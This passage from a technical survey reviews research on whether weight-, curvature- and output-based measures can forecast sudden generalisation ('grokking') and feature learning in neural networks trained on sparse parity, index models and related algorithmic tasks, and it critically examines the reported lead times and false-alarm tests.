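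The same trick fails on bits, because squaring x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ gives 2 + 2x₂x₃x₄. Any other function of the label and x₁ also depends on bits 2, 3 and 4 only through their product, so the learner still has to find three bits together. Transforming the label doesn't help with the Gaussian parity sign(z₁z₂z₃) either. Its label takes only two values, so every function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The label is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree less than 3, so the generative leap is 3 and learning takes about d^1.5 samples.

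Damian and colleagues designed a special algorithm to reach this bound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can also learn many polynomial targets from about d samples, in about d² total time. These figures leave out factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. In their setup, gradient descent trains the first layer and then the second, and the activation must behave like a quadratic near zero.

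Zhang and colleagues' main assumption is that one second-order average, E[ℓ′(0, y)·xxᵀ], reveals every hidden direction. Here ℓ′(0, y) is the slope of the loss when the network outputs zero, so the choice of loss determines how the label is transformed. The assumption excludes targets for which a learner must find some directions before it can detect others, and it requires a loss that suits the target. With the squared loss, ℓ′ is proportional to y, and the average is zero for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. They acknowledge that such failures are easy to construct for any fixed loss, but expect that a different loss will usually work.

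Early in training, each neuron repeatedly multiplies its weights by approximately this averaged matrix. The weights grow fastest along directions with large eigenvalues, and noise from the finite sample has smaller eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8 for two hidden directions and 0.3 for the noise. In 10,000 dimensions, a neuron starts with about 0.01 of its weight along each hidden direction and nearly all the rest in noise.

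After 4 multiplications, the noise is still 0.8 times as large as the component along the stronger direction. After 10, the noise is less than a thousandth as large as that component, while the component along the weaker direction is 11% as large. After 50, the weaker component is only about 0.001% as large as the stronger one. The first layer therefore has to train long enough to remove the noise but stop before the weaker direction disappears. A measure of how much of each neuron's weight lies inside the true subspace would keep rising towards 1 even as the network lost one of the two directions.

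Montanari and Wang ask how many samples per input dimension a network needs when the sample count and the dimension grow together. They analyse two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons, Gaussian inputs and fixed output weights, trained on the full data set at every step. They divide the hidden directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is hard if the input's component along it still averages zero given the label and the components along all the easy directions. For instance, if y is a symmetric function of z₁ and z₂, swapping the two flips the sign of z₁ − z₂ but changes neither y nor z₁ + z₂. The difference is therefore hard, while the sum is generally easy.

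The network begins to learn the easy directions within a fixed number of steps, at any ratio of samples to dimensions, but makes no comparable progress on the hard directions in that time. Later progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Above a critical ratio, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, and the corresponding eigenvector partly aligns with the hard directions. The loss curves downwards along this eigenvector, so even a tiny component of the weights in that direction can grow.

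For a single neuron learning g(z) = z², the predicted threshold is about 6 samples per dimension, whereas the best known efficient algorithm needs 0.5. In simulations with 60 trials per setting, the success rate rose near the predicted value. The earlier run in which alignment followed a long period of overfitting used 17.5 samples per dimension, well above the threshold. Closer to the threshold, the eigenvalue is less separated and learning takes longer, so a run stopped too early could be mistaken for one that fails to learn.

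The theorem shows that the Hessian changes at the threshold, but only for a fixed number of training steps. Montanari and Wang use a heuristic argument and simulations to support the claim that this change triggers learning. The eigenvalue would be an attractive progress measure because anyone with the training data can compute it without knowing the hidden directions. However, Montanari and Wang use it to explain the threshold and don't test whether it gives advance warning of learning.

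### How abrupt transitions add up to a smooth loss

The targets so far have had few enough transitions that each one is visible as a step in the loss. When many transitions happen at different times, the total loss can look smooth. One example is multitask sparse parity, in which each input includes a task label and each task has its own hidden bits. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) uses it to model a network that acquires skills one at a time.

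Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks, each the parity of two bits. The most common task appeared twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, but the total loss fell over a span 22.6 times broader than the median task's transition.

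The task frequencies explain much of this. The most common task makes up 21% of the examples and the rarest 0.3%, so learning the rarest hardly changes the total loss. The six most common tasks account for just over half of the initial loss, so the total can halve while the network still performs at chance on the other 58.

The network usually learned more common tasks earlier, but frequency was far from a perfect predictor of the order. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. It was −0.77 and −0.71 with two new sets of starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 with two new assignments of frequencies to tasks.

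Additive single-index targets, the subject of *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025), can produce a similar effect without separate tasks. Consider

y = Σⱼ (1/j)·h₃(uⱼ·x)

where the directions uⱼ are perpendicular to one another. Suppose a different neuron learns each direction without interference, starting from an overlap of 0.01. The gradient for direction j is j times weaker than for the first, so the earlier equation for s = 3 gives

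1/mⱼ(t) = 100 − t/j

The network finds direction j at about time 100j, and finding it removes 1/j² from the squared loss. The loss left after K directions is about 1/K, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the loss. The first transition would be easy to see, since it removes 61% of the initial loss. The eleventh removes 9% of what remains, and the hundred-and-first only 1%.

Meanwhile, the network makes hidden progress on the other directions. At time 1,000, when it has found ten directions, its overlap with the twentieth has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. The twentieth direction is halfway to its transition but has contributed almost nothing to the fall in total loss.

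Tasks can also share components. In the hierarchical sparse parity of Minniti and colleagues, a task may combine its own parity with the output of another task, using a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private bit with a three-bit parity shared by eight tasks. Until the network can compute either part, the lowest achievable loss is 0.81 bits. One part alone determines the output half the time and otherwise leaves both outputs equally likely, so the lowest achievable loss falls to 0.5 bits once the network can compute one part, and to zero once it can compute both.

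One task in their run followed this pattern closely. The network learned the task's private part by step 750, after which the loss stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps. It first solved the task perfectly at step 11,400. But the measured signal for the shared parity crossed its 80% threshold only at step 12,550, so an alarm at that threshold would have come too late. This was a single run, and as Minniti and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that the network computes the two parts separately.

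A network also doesn't always learn a component before the task that contains it. In a two-level hierarchy, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the combined tasks appeared relative to their components. When the combined tasks were 1.1 times as frequent, the network learned the component first in all 96 cases. When they were five times as frequent, with the same target functions, it learned the combined task first in 73 of 96 cases. In most cases at the higher frequency, then, watching for the component would have given no warning that the network was about to learn the combined task.

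Minniti and colleagues also show how such transitions could produce the power-law curves that researchers often fit to training losses. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+α), and a network learns the K most common skills, the remaining loss is proportional to K^−α. In networks of ten different widths, the fitted exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The fits against the amount of training data were less stable. In one case the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the fit gave 0.43 in the earlier half of the chosen period and 0.12 in the later half.

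A smooth total loss could therefore result from many sudden jumps on individual tasks, but it is not evidence for them, because gradual progress on every task could produce the same curve. To tell the two apart, we have to measure the loss on each task separately, which requires knowing how to divide the data into tasks.

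## Do the measures still give warning when training data are reused?

Most evidence for hidden progress on parities comes from online training, where sampling errors differ from batch to batch and largely cancel over a long run. When a network trains repeatedly on a fixed data set, the same errors recur on every pass and can move the weights as steadily as the real signal does.

For example, a ReLU neuron learning a parity of 3 bits out of 40 might start with all its weights at 1 and a bias that activates it only when the sum of the bits is more than one standard deviation above zero. The true average gradient is then about 0.006 on a relevant weight and almost zero on an irrelevant one. But in a sample of 1,000 examples, the average gradient on each weight is typically off by about 0.013, so at first an irrelevant weight can drift twice as fast as a relevant one. Reducing this error to a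 quarter of the true gradient on a relevant weight would take about 70,000 examples.

Networks can learn from far fewer examples because some neurons start with a stronger signal. But large or steady weight movements are no longer good evidence that a network is learning the rule.

### What weight decay does after memorisation

A network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 40 inputs has about 42,000 parameters, so it can fit 1,000 examples without finding the relevant bits. Suppose it trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label (1 or −1) and f(x) is the output. Once an example's output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, its loss is zero and it no longer contributes to the gradient. When every example has reached this point, only weight decay still changes the weights. It shrinks them until some outputs fall below 1 in size, and those examples then produce gradients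 again. The weights can therefore keep changing long after the network has fitted the data, with weight decay continually favouring solutions that need smaller weights.

According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), grokking occurs when a task has both a memorising and a generalising solution, and the generalising one is slower to learn but produces larger outputs from weights of the same norm. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight and bias quadruples the output. A solution that produces twice the output at the same norm can therefore reach the required output with half the squared norm, so weight decay favours it.

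The same paper hypothesises that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical data set size, memorisation would need smaller weights than the general rule. This could explain why Edelman and colleagues saw grokking on parities when the data set was barely large enough, since the general rule would have only a small advantage there.

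Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, though. Chou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay, while their weight norm increased.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, give an example of a delay without weight decay. A linear model has two inputs, one with variance 1 and the other with a small variance ε. Gradient descent soon fits the training data using the first input, but it corrects the weight on the second input at a rate proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error in that weight takes about 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. On test inputs where this weight matters, the model fails until the error is small enough. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob propose rescaling each layer's gradient so that it is equally strong in all its principal directions. On sparse parity,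 networks trained this way generalised much sooner than those trained with ordinary gradient descent. A forecast calibrated with one optimiser may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same data and network.

### A sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined which neurons produce a network's predictions before and after grokking. They trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of the (40, 3)-parity task, with hinge loss and five random seeds. The learning rate was 0.1 and the weight decay 0.01. In the usual implementation, these settings multiply every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight with no gradient halves about every 700 steps, or 22 passes over the data.

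To find the active part of a network, they removed neurons in order of incoming weight size, smallest first, and looked for the smallest set of remaining neurons that left every prediction unchanged. This set was large during memorisation, but after grokking it contained only 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

The active set shrank by orders of magnitude at the same time as the test loss fell. Computing its size requires only the training data, so it is a convenient sign that the transition is happening, but it gives no advance warning.

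The weight norms of individual neurons changed slightly earlier. The neurons that ended up in the sparse subnetwork had about the same average norm as the others until just before the transition, when their norm began to grow rapidly. But Merrill and colleagues could select these neurons only after training. During the plateau, an observer would not know which 6 or 8 of the 1,000 neurons to watch. Watching the largest would not help, because the neurons that dominated during memorisation also grew slightly before grokking and then shrank towards zero.

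The size of the lead is uncertain too. The test set had 100 examples, so the measured accuracy of a network at chance has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A rise in test accuracy to 55% before the norms changed could have gone undetected.

After the transition, the sparse subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions on the test set, while the remaining neurons became worse at reproducing them. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks. They found the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001 and with parities of 4 bits.

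They also speculate about what the small subnetworks compute. One neuron for each of the 2³ = 8 settings of the relevant bits is enough to represent the parity, and they construct a version with 6. A 4-neuron solution also exists, based on the zigzag function of the sum of the three bits, but none of their networks learned it. A matching neuron count is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

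### Representation and readout

The features in the hidden layer may be improving even before the neurons of the final subnetwork grow. Chou and colleagues looked for such changes by separating each network's last linear layer, the readout, from the layers before it. The earlier layers compute a representation of the input, and the readout turns it into a prediction. One of their parity experiments used almost the same setup as Merrill and colleagues', with 1,000 hidden neurons, 40 input bits, 3 relevant bits and 1,200 training examples.

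The critical dimension of a network's representation falls as the two classes become easier to separate. It fell gradually during training, whereas it should have stayed flat and then dropped if the features had stayed fixed until grokking began. Across sparse parity and two other algorithmic tasks, each learned by a fully connected network and a transformer, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs happened before test accuracy began to rise. On test inputs, the share was 5% to 50%.

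For the readout, they measured how strongly the representations cluster by label. This alignment is high when inputs with the same label have larger inner products with each other than with inputs of the other label. Under idealised conditions, the unnormalised alignment is proportional to the initial rate at which the squared loss would fall if a new readout were trained from zero on the frozen representation. Before grokking, the alignment was clearly higher on training inputs than on test inputs, and the difference faded as the networks generalised.

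Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts to the training examples first, while the representation is already improving but more slowly. Test accuracy rises once the representation is good enough for the readout to work on new inputs. The alignment depends only on the representation, so it is indirect evidence about the readout. It shows the direction in which the features would push a readout, but doesn't measure how the readout's weights changed.

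These results are better evidence of early progress than the neuron norms, because they don't require knowing which neurons will matter, but they don't yet provide a usable warning. The share of the fall that happens before grokking depends on the final value, which an observer doesn't know during training. A 5% share could also be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Estimating a false-alarm rate requires negative runs, in which the network doesn't generalise, but Chou and colleagues used runs that generalised without the usual delay for comparison. For sparse parity, they obtained these partly by using 5,000 training examples. The sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked with only one of its three seeds, so the other two may qualify as negative runs, but two are far too few to estimate a rate.

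The critical dimension can also rise, rather than fall, before test accuracy improves. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by 6 and used only 1,000 training images. Test accuracy rose late, to about 80%, after the critical dimension had increased. They call this spurious grokking because both the delay and the worsening representation disappeared under standard training. Still, anyone watching for a fall in the critical dimension would have missed the improvement.

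### Early progress in the outputs

Sometimes a network's outputs are enough to show partial progress. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, for example, Ma (2026) trained small transformers to compute many parities of an 11-bit input at once. The first of the 12 outputs is constant, and the others are the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on up to all 11. The longer parities depend on most of the input, so this is not sparse parity. Accuracy on training and held-out inputs rose at about the same time, so it isn't typical grokking either.

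Sixteen transformers shared one fixed training set of 1,280 examples and differed only in their starting weights and the order of their batches. Ma counted an input as solved only if all 12 outputs were correct, and called the share of solved inputs the block accuracy. The runs first reached a block accuracy of 80% between epochs 65 and 337. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Twenty epochs before each run reached this threshold, an average of 88.6% of individual outputs were already correct. The truth overlap, the average product of an output between −1 and 1 and the correct sign, was 0.74. Yet the average block accuracy was only 39%.

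Much of the later jump comes from the way block accuracy is defined. If each of 12 outputs is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, the block accuracy is a¹². This gives 23% when a is 0.886 and 80% when a is 0.982. The actual block accuracy was higher than 23% because errors tended to occur together. An observer can see the earlier progress by scoring the outputs separately, without having to look inside the network as with a single parity. The early scores may also include some memorisation, because Ma evaluated these runs on all 2,048 possible inputs, and the training set probably contained about 950 of them.

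Confidence, which Ma defines as the average squared output, would be more useful as a warning because it can be computed without labels. In the 40 epochs before the threshold, it stayed within 0.015 of the truth overlap on average, so it rose together with actual progress.

But networks that only memorise become confident too. With 64 training examples, two runs remained confident in wrong answers through epoch 350, with block accuracy below 10%, so an alarm based on confidence would have been false in both. Comparing several networks helps to detect such cases. When Ma trained transformers on 64 examples or fewer, they made confident predictions about the longer parities but disagreed with one another, whereas with 256 examples they agreed and were nearly always right. This comparison doesn't require labels either, but it requires training several networks and would fail if they all made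 the same mistake.

It is also unclear what a forecast should predict on this task, because all 16 runs that passed 80% block accuracy later fell below 50% and then recovered at least once.

### A parity task on which older measures gave little warning

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. Lin and Wang trained networks to tell whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). Each number has its own 48 inputs, exactly one of which is switched on. The training set contained 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. The networks had four hidden layers of 128 neurons and were trained with a strong weight decay of 5.

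Lin and Wang tested several older progress measures on four runs with clear grokking:

- **Weight movement.** The distance between the current and starting weights levelled off early in training and then changed little.
- **The parity feature.** They measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer followed the correct pattern, a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of pairs. This share stayed near zero throughout the plateau and rose only as the network generalised.
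- **The rule-aligned loss.** They kept only the part of the output that followed the checkerboard and measured its loss on test pairs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs.

Fifty epochs is only two of their measurement intervals at that stage of training. The last two measures were computed using the correct rule, so a detector without access to that rule is unlikely to do better.

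The result for weight movement is less informative than it looks. Barak and colleagues plotted the largest movement of any single weight, whereas Lin and Wang measured the total movement of all the weights relative to their starting norm. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 5, a weight without a gradient shrinks by 0.5% at every step. After 375 steps, when one example run first fitted its training data, such a weight is only 15% of its starting size. Once little remains of the starting weights, the distance from them depends mainly on the current norm, which stayed within about 4% of its step-375 value for most of the plateau. The weights could therefore have turned steadily towards the solution without changing this measure much.

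The parity feature may also have grown unnoticed. It is measured as a share of the total squared activity, so a rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean a tenfold increase in amplitude but still look like zero on an ordinary plot. The lack of a signal in the rule-aligned loss is harder to dismiss, because this loss should have changed if the network's outputs had contained a useful amount of the correct rule during the plateau.

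In sparse parity, the weights on the relevant bits can separate from all the others. Parity matching has no fixed set of irrelevant weights for these measures to use as a comparison, because the network has to sort all 48 possible values of each input into even and odd. The negative result therefore shows that the older measures don't work on every task that involves parity, but it doesn't contradict the findings on sparse parity.

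The choice of runs may also have made early progress less likely to appear. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, of which 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. They kept runs in which at least 5,000 epochs passed between fitting the training data and reaching 60% test accuracy, and in which accuracy rose from 55% to 75% within 1,000 epochs. Only 105 runs met all the criteria. These criteria excluded networks that improved gradually, in which a progress measure would have been most likely to change early.

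### Testing a network with brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang disturbed the network and observed what happened later, rather than measuring it at one moment. They saved the complete state of a run on the plateau and made ten copies. In each copy, they raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored the original value and continued training. They recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalised than the undisturbed run, and repeated the procedure every 25 epochs along the plateau.

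Early in the plateau, the size of a change in weight decay had no consistent relationship to how much the timing of generalisation shifted. From around epochs 5,000 to 5,500 in the example run, larger increases made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Test accuracy was still at chance then and did not reach 90% until about 4,000 epochs later.

Lin and Wang also measured the test loss along a straight line between the weights of the undisturbed run and those of a copy, each taken when it first reached 95% test accuracy. For early disturbances the loss often rose sharply along the line, so the two runs had found solutions separated by a region of high loss. For later disturbances it hardly rose at all. Early changes in weight decay can apparently send a network towards a different solution, which would make their effect on timing irregular, while later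 changes mostly alter its speed.

The same pattern appeared in 30 parity-matching runs and in 24 runs on a parity of 3 bits out of 50 with 550 training examples. In parity matching, changes in the overall weight norm do not explain the pattern, because they were almost uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the responses were (median within-run correlation −0.03).

These responses reveal a change during the plateau that the older measures didn't detect, but they can't give advance warning in their present form. To learn whether the copies made at epoch 5,000 are in order, someone has to train them until they generalise. Anyone with enough computing power to do that ahead of the main run could more simply train one undisturbed copy to the end and see when it generalises. The method is therefore more useful for studying how grokking develops than for predicting it.

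It also takes a lot of computation. The example run alone needed 3,310 copies. Even if each had stopped as soon as it generalised, the copies would have taken about 17 million epochs in total, compared with fewer than 10,000 for the run itself. Across the two parity tasks and modular addition, Lin and Wang trained 239,260 copies of 70 runs, including 89,750 for the 24 sparse-parity runs.

Lin and Wang did not test the older measures, developed for online training, on those 24 sparse-parity runs. Doing so would show whether these measures still give warning when the data are reused, and it would need no extra copies. They selected the 24 runs from 508, in part by requiring test accuracy to rise without reversal once it had reached 60%. A fair test of false alarms would also have to include the excluded runs, especially any that never generalised.

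## Can feature learning be detected from the weights alone?

Lin and Wang trained thousands of copies of a network to find a change on the plateau. A weight-based detector would take far less computation, because it needs only a saved copy of the weights. It would also work on a model whose training data is unreleased. The simplest candidate detectors use a matrix built from the first layer.

### What WᵀW contains

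Let W now stand for a network's first-layer weights, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Multiplying W by its own transpose gives

(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ = the sum over all neurons of (weight on input i) × (weight on input j)

Each diagonal entry is the total squared weight on one input. If a network has learned a parity, the k largest diagonal entries should correspond to the inputs in its support.

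Four neurons with the activation z³ show this exactly. Their weights on bits 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and their weights on every other bit are zero. Their outputs add up to 24x₁x₂x₃. The three relevant columns of W are perpendicular to each other, so WᵀW has a 4 in each of the first three diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) studies networks with the activation zᵏ that separate the two labels by the largest possible margin for a given size of the weights, measured in one particular norm. It proves that every neuron with nonzero weights in such a network has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero weights on the others. A network trained by gradient descent with matching regularisation came close to this solution.

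That result describes the end of training. Early on, the relevant entries have to stand out from random variation. With 1,000 neurons, 50 inputs and independent starting weights of standard deviation s, the diagonal entries vary by about 4.5%, and the largest of the 50 is typically no more than 14% above average. If training moves every relevant weight by δ, in a direction unrelated to its starting sign, the relevant diagonal entries grow by a fraction δ²/s², so they stand out once δ is about 37% of s. A change that small would not be detectable in any single weight. An observer who also has the starting weights can subtract them, as the largest-movement measure does, and may see the change sooner.

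For index models, the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW are more useful than its diagonal, because a hidden direction usually mixes many inputs. The first eigenvector is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (w·v)² over all neurons, where w is a neuron's weight vector. If most neurons have turned towards one hidden direction, v is close to that direction, and with several hidden directions the leading eigenvectors approximately span the index space.

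WᵀW can miss directions that already appear in the curvature of the loss, such as the hard directions in Montanari and Wang's analysis, but computing the curvature requires training data.

### The average gradient outer product

WᵀW counts every neuron, including any that the output layer ignores. A related matrix measures how strongly the network's output depends on each input. For a network f with one output, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

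G = the average over inputs x of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

For the function x₁x₂x₃, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, whose square is always 1. The product of two different derivatives, such as x₂x₃ · x₁x₃ = x₁x₂, averages to zero. So G has three ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the same as WᵀW in the four-neuron example apart from scale.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) claims that this agreement holds in every layer, with WᵀW proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. It found closer agreement in networks where theorists expect feature learning, such as those with small starting weights. Later papers allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between WᵀW and the square root of the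 AGOP in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

The agreement can fail, however. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed cases in which the AGOP is nearly uncorrelated with WᵀW. They also derived an exact formula to replace it. When training with weight decay λ comes to rest, the total gradient is zero:

λW + ∂L/∂W = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

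WᵀW = −(1/λ) × the average over examples of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ

where h is the layer's input and ∇ₕℓ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to h. This formula explains what WᵀW contains in a finished network, but it doesn't apply during the plateau, and its right-hand side requires labelled data. The AGOP requires inputs without labels. For a parity anyone can generate those, since they are random bits, but for a language model they would have to be representative text.

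Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the AGOP on sparse parities with a recursive feature machine, which adds feature learning to a kernel method. It fits a kernel predictor, computes the predictor's AGOP, uses that matrix to reweight the inputs, and repeats. With 50-bit inputs, they used 500 examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. After five rounds, the large entries of the matrix were on the support, and a version based on their formula gave almost the same result. With only 25,000 examples for k = 4, the method went through an abrupt transition like a neural network's. These experiments show that the AGOP can find a parity's support but did not test whether it gives advance warning in a network trained by gradient descent.

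Mallinar and colleagues came closer to such a test, on a different task. They trained recursive feature machines to compute remainders, such as the remainder when a + b is divided by 61. The training loss was zero in every round, and the test loss stayed flat for about eight rounds before it fell. Meanwhile, one block of the AGOP steadily became circulant, with constant entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges.

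They tracked this change by the block's distance from a circulant matrix and by the similarity between the current AGOP and the final one. In neural networks, both measures improved for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss did not. But the first requires knowing the correct pattern, and the second requires a fully trained network, so neither could have served as a warning.

The features limited how fast the networks learned. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, networks trained on 17.5% of the data reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the usual inputs had not after 3,000. The features also involve many directions, so they are not low-rank, and a detector that looks for a handful of large eigenvalues could miss them.

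### When a feature disappears into the noise

An observer without the target or a finished network for comparison has to decide which eigenvalues are too large to be noise. The standard method uses random-matrix theory. If the entries of an n × n matrix W are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, then for large n its singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW) fill the range from 0 to 2, called the bulk.

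A feature adds a term θ·avᵀ to the weight matrix, where a and v have length 1. The vector v is the feature's direction among the inputs, a describes how strongly each neuron responds to it, and θ is its strength. If θ is at most 1, the largest singular value tends to 2 and the cosine between the leading singular vector and v tends to zero. If θ is larger, the singular value tends to θ + 1/θ and the cosine to √(1 − 1/θ²).

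| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

A feature that grows steadily from 0 to 1.5 is therefore invisible for the first two thirds of its growth. Even at 1.1, the shift is no bigger than random variation in a matrix with 1,000 rows. Yet someone who knew a and v could detect the feature at a strength of 0.1 by computing aᵀWv, which equals θ plus noise of about 0.03.

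By the same theory, for a network with r neurons and n inputs, a relevant bit produces an outlier when δ/s exceeds (n/r)^(1/4). With 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs, this threshold is 47%, somewhat higher than the 37% at which the diagonal reveals the bit. With 10,000 inputs, the threshold is 178%, compared with about 45% for the diagonal. The diagonal works better because a parity depends on individual inputs. It has no such advantage for a Gaussian index model, whose hidden direction can point anywhere.

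An outlier can also appear without any feature. If the entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix have a mean of 0.002, only 6% of their standard deviation, that nonzero mean acts like a feature of strength 2.

### Curvature along training

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested whether the order of two gradient steps matters. One run takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and a second run starts from the same weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the two runs' first steps. It is zero if the gradient doesn't change as the weights change. The detector signals a warning when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. It needs labelled training batches as well as the weights.

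Xu trained small transformers on two tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, it predicts how deeply brackets are nested. Of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, 11 had an alarm 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking, and one grokked without an alarm. In all 15 Dyck runs that grokked, the alarm came 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking.

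An alarm fixed at step 1,000 would have done slightly better than the defect, because all 27 of these runs grokked after that step. The defect also gives little indication of which run will grok first. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 each time, but grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu fits a power law relating lead time to grokking time and interprets it as a predictable warning window. But when alarms always come early, lead time nearly equals grokking time, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

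The lead times also depend on what counts as grokking. Those figures date grokking to the first of three consecutive test accuracies of at least 98%. When Xu instead used the first accuracy of at least 95%, the average lead fell from 4,733 steps to 800 in the three Dyck runs and from 5,767 to 2,033 in three SCAN runs.

Memorisation may trigger the alarm. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the square of the gradient's size. That distance is roughly proportional to the curvature times the gradient's size, so the defect is roughly proportional to the curvature divided by the gradient's size. When the network fits its training data, its gradients shrink, and the defect rises unless the curvature shrinks at least as fast. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold in control networks that never grokked.

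Xu reports no false positives among six controls on SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that none of the six grokked. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require counting how many of them set off the alarm. The controls also had no weight decay, so they differed from the other runs from the first step. Runs that have the same settings as those other runs but happen not to grok would be a harder test.

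Xu's interventions suggest that the directions in which the end points differ matter for learning. On Dyck, pushing the weights once along such a direction cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. The same push prevented grokking on SCAN and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Removing the part of the gradient outside the subspace that training had mainly used delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But removing useful parts of the gradient would slow learning even if the defect were not a reliable warning.

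The same paper includes several measures that do use only the weights. One compares the two largest singular values of the query matrix, which a transformer's attention layers use with a key matrix to determine which positions to combine. On both tasks, the gap between these values was still small when the network grokked and kept growing for thousands of steps. Weight decay seems to have widened it after the network had generalised.

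Another weight-only measure, the size of W_QW_K − W_KW_Q for the query and key matrices, changed earlier. It fell during training, rose briefly to a small peak, and then fell further. The peak came an average of 400 steps before test accuracy reached 95% on Dyck, and 1,667 steps before on SCAN. But it came at step 600 in all three Dyck runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, so again the step count alone would have given the same information. One of the Dyck runs also grokked at step 600, leaving no lead time. In addition, an observer can recognise a peak only after it has passed.

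A third measure, which requires the history of the weights, is the share of their movement over training that lies along a single direction. In one Dyck run, this share peaked 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, it was still rising as the network grokked, so a detector that relies on a peak would have missed the transition.

### Heavy tails and correlation traps

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) uses two detectors that need neither data nor earlier checkpoints. The first is the heavy-tail exponent α, defined by assuming that the density of large eigenvalues λ of a layer's WᵀW falls like λ^(−α). Eigenvalues above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer than those above that size when α = 3, but only ten times rarer when α = 2. In the theory the paper uses, an α above about 5 or 6 indicates nearly random weights, 2 is ideal, and an α below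 2 indicates overfitting.

They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training images, and then fell again while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse anti-grokking. At the end of each phase, the exponents were:

| Phase | Steps | First layer | Second layer | Average |
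|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100,000 | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 4.0 ± 0.6 |
| After grokking | 1 million | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 2.9 ± 0.2 |
| After the collapse | 10 million | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

The exponent clearly separates the collapse from the two earlier phases. The change at grokking is smaller, and in the second layer it is within the stated error. Prakash and Martin describe the drop at grokking as coinciding with generalisation, so it does not give advance warning. They also say that a fall below 2 foreshadows the collapse, but measuring a lead time would require applying a fixed alarm rule to individual runs.

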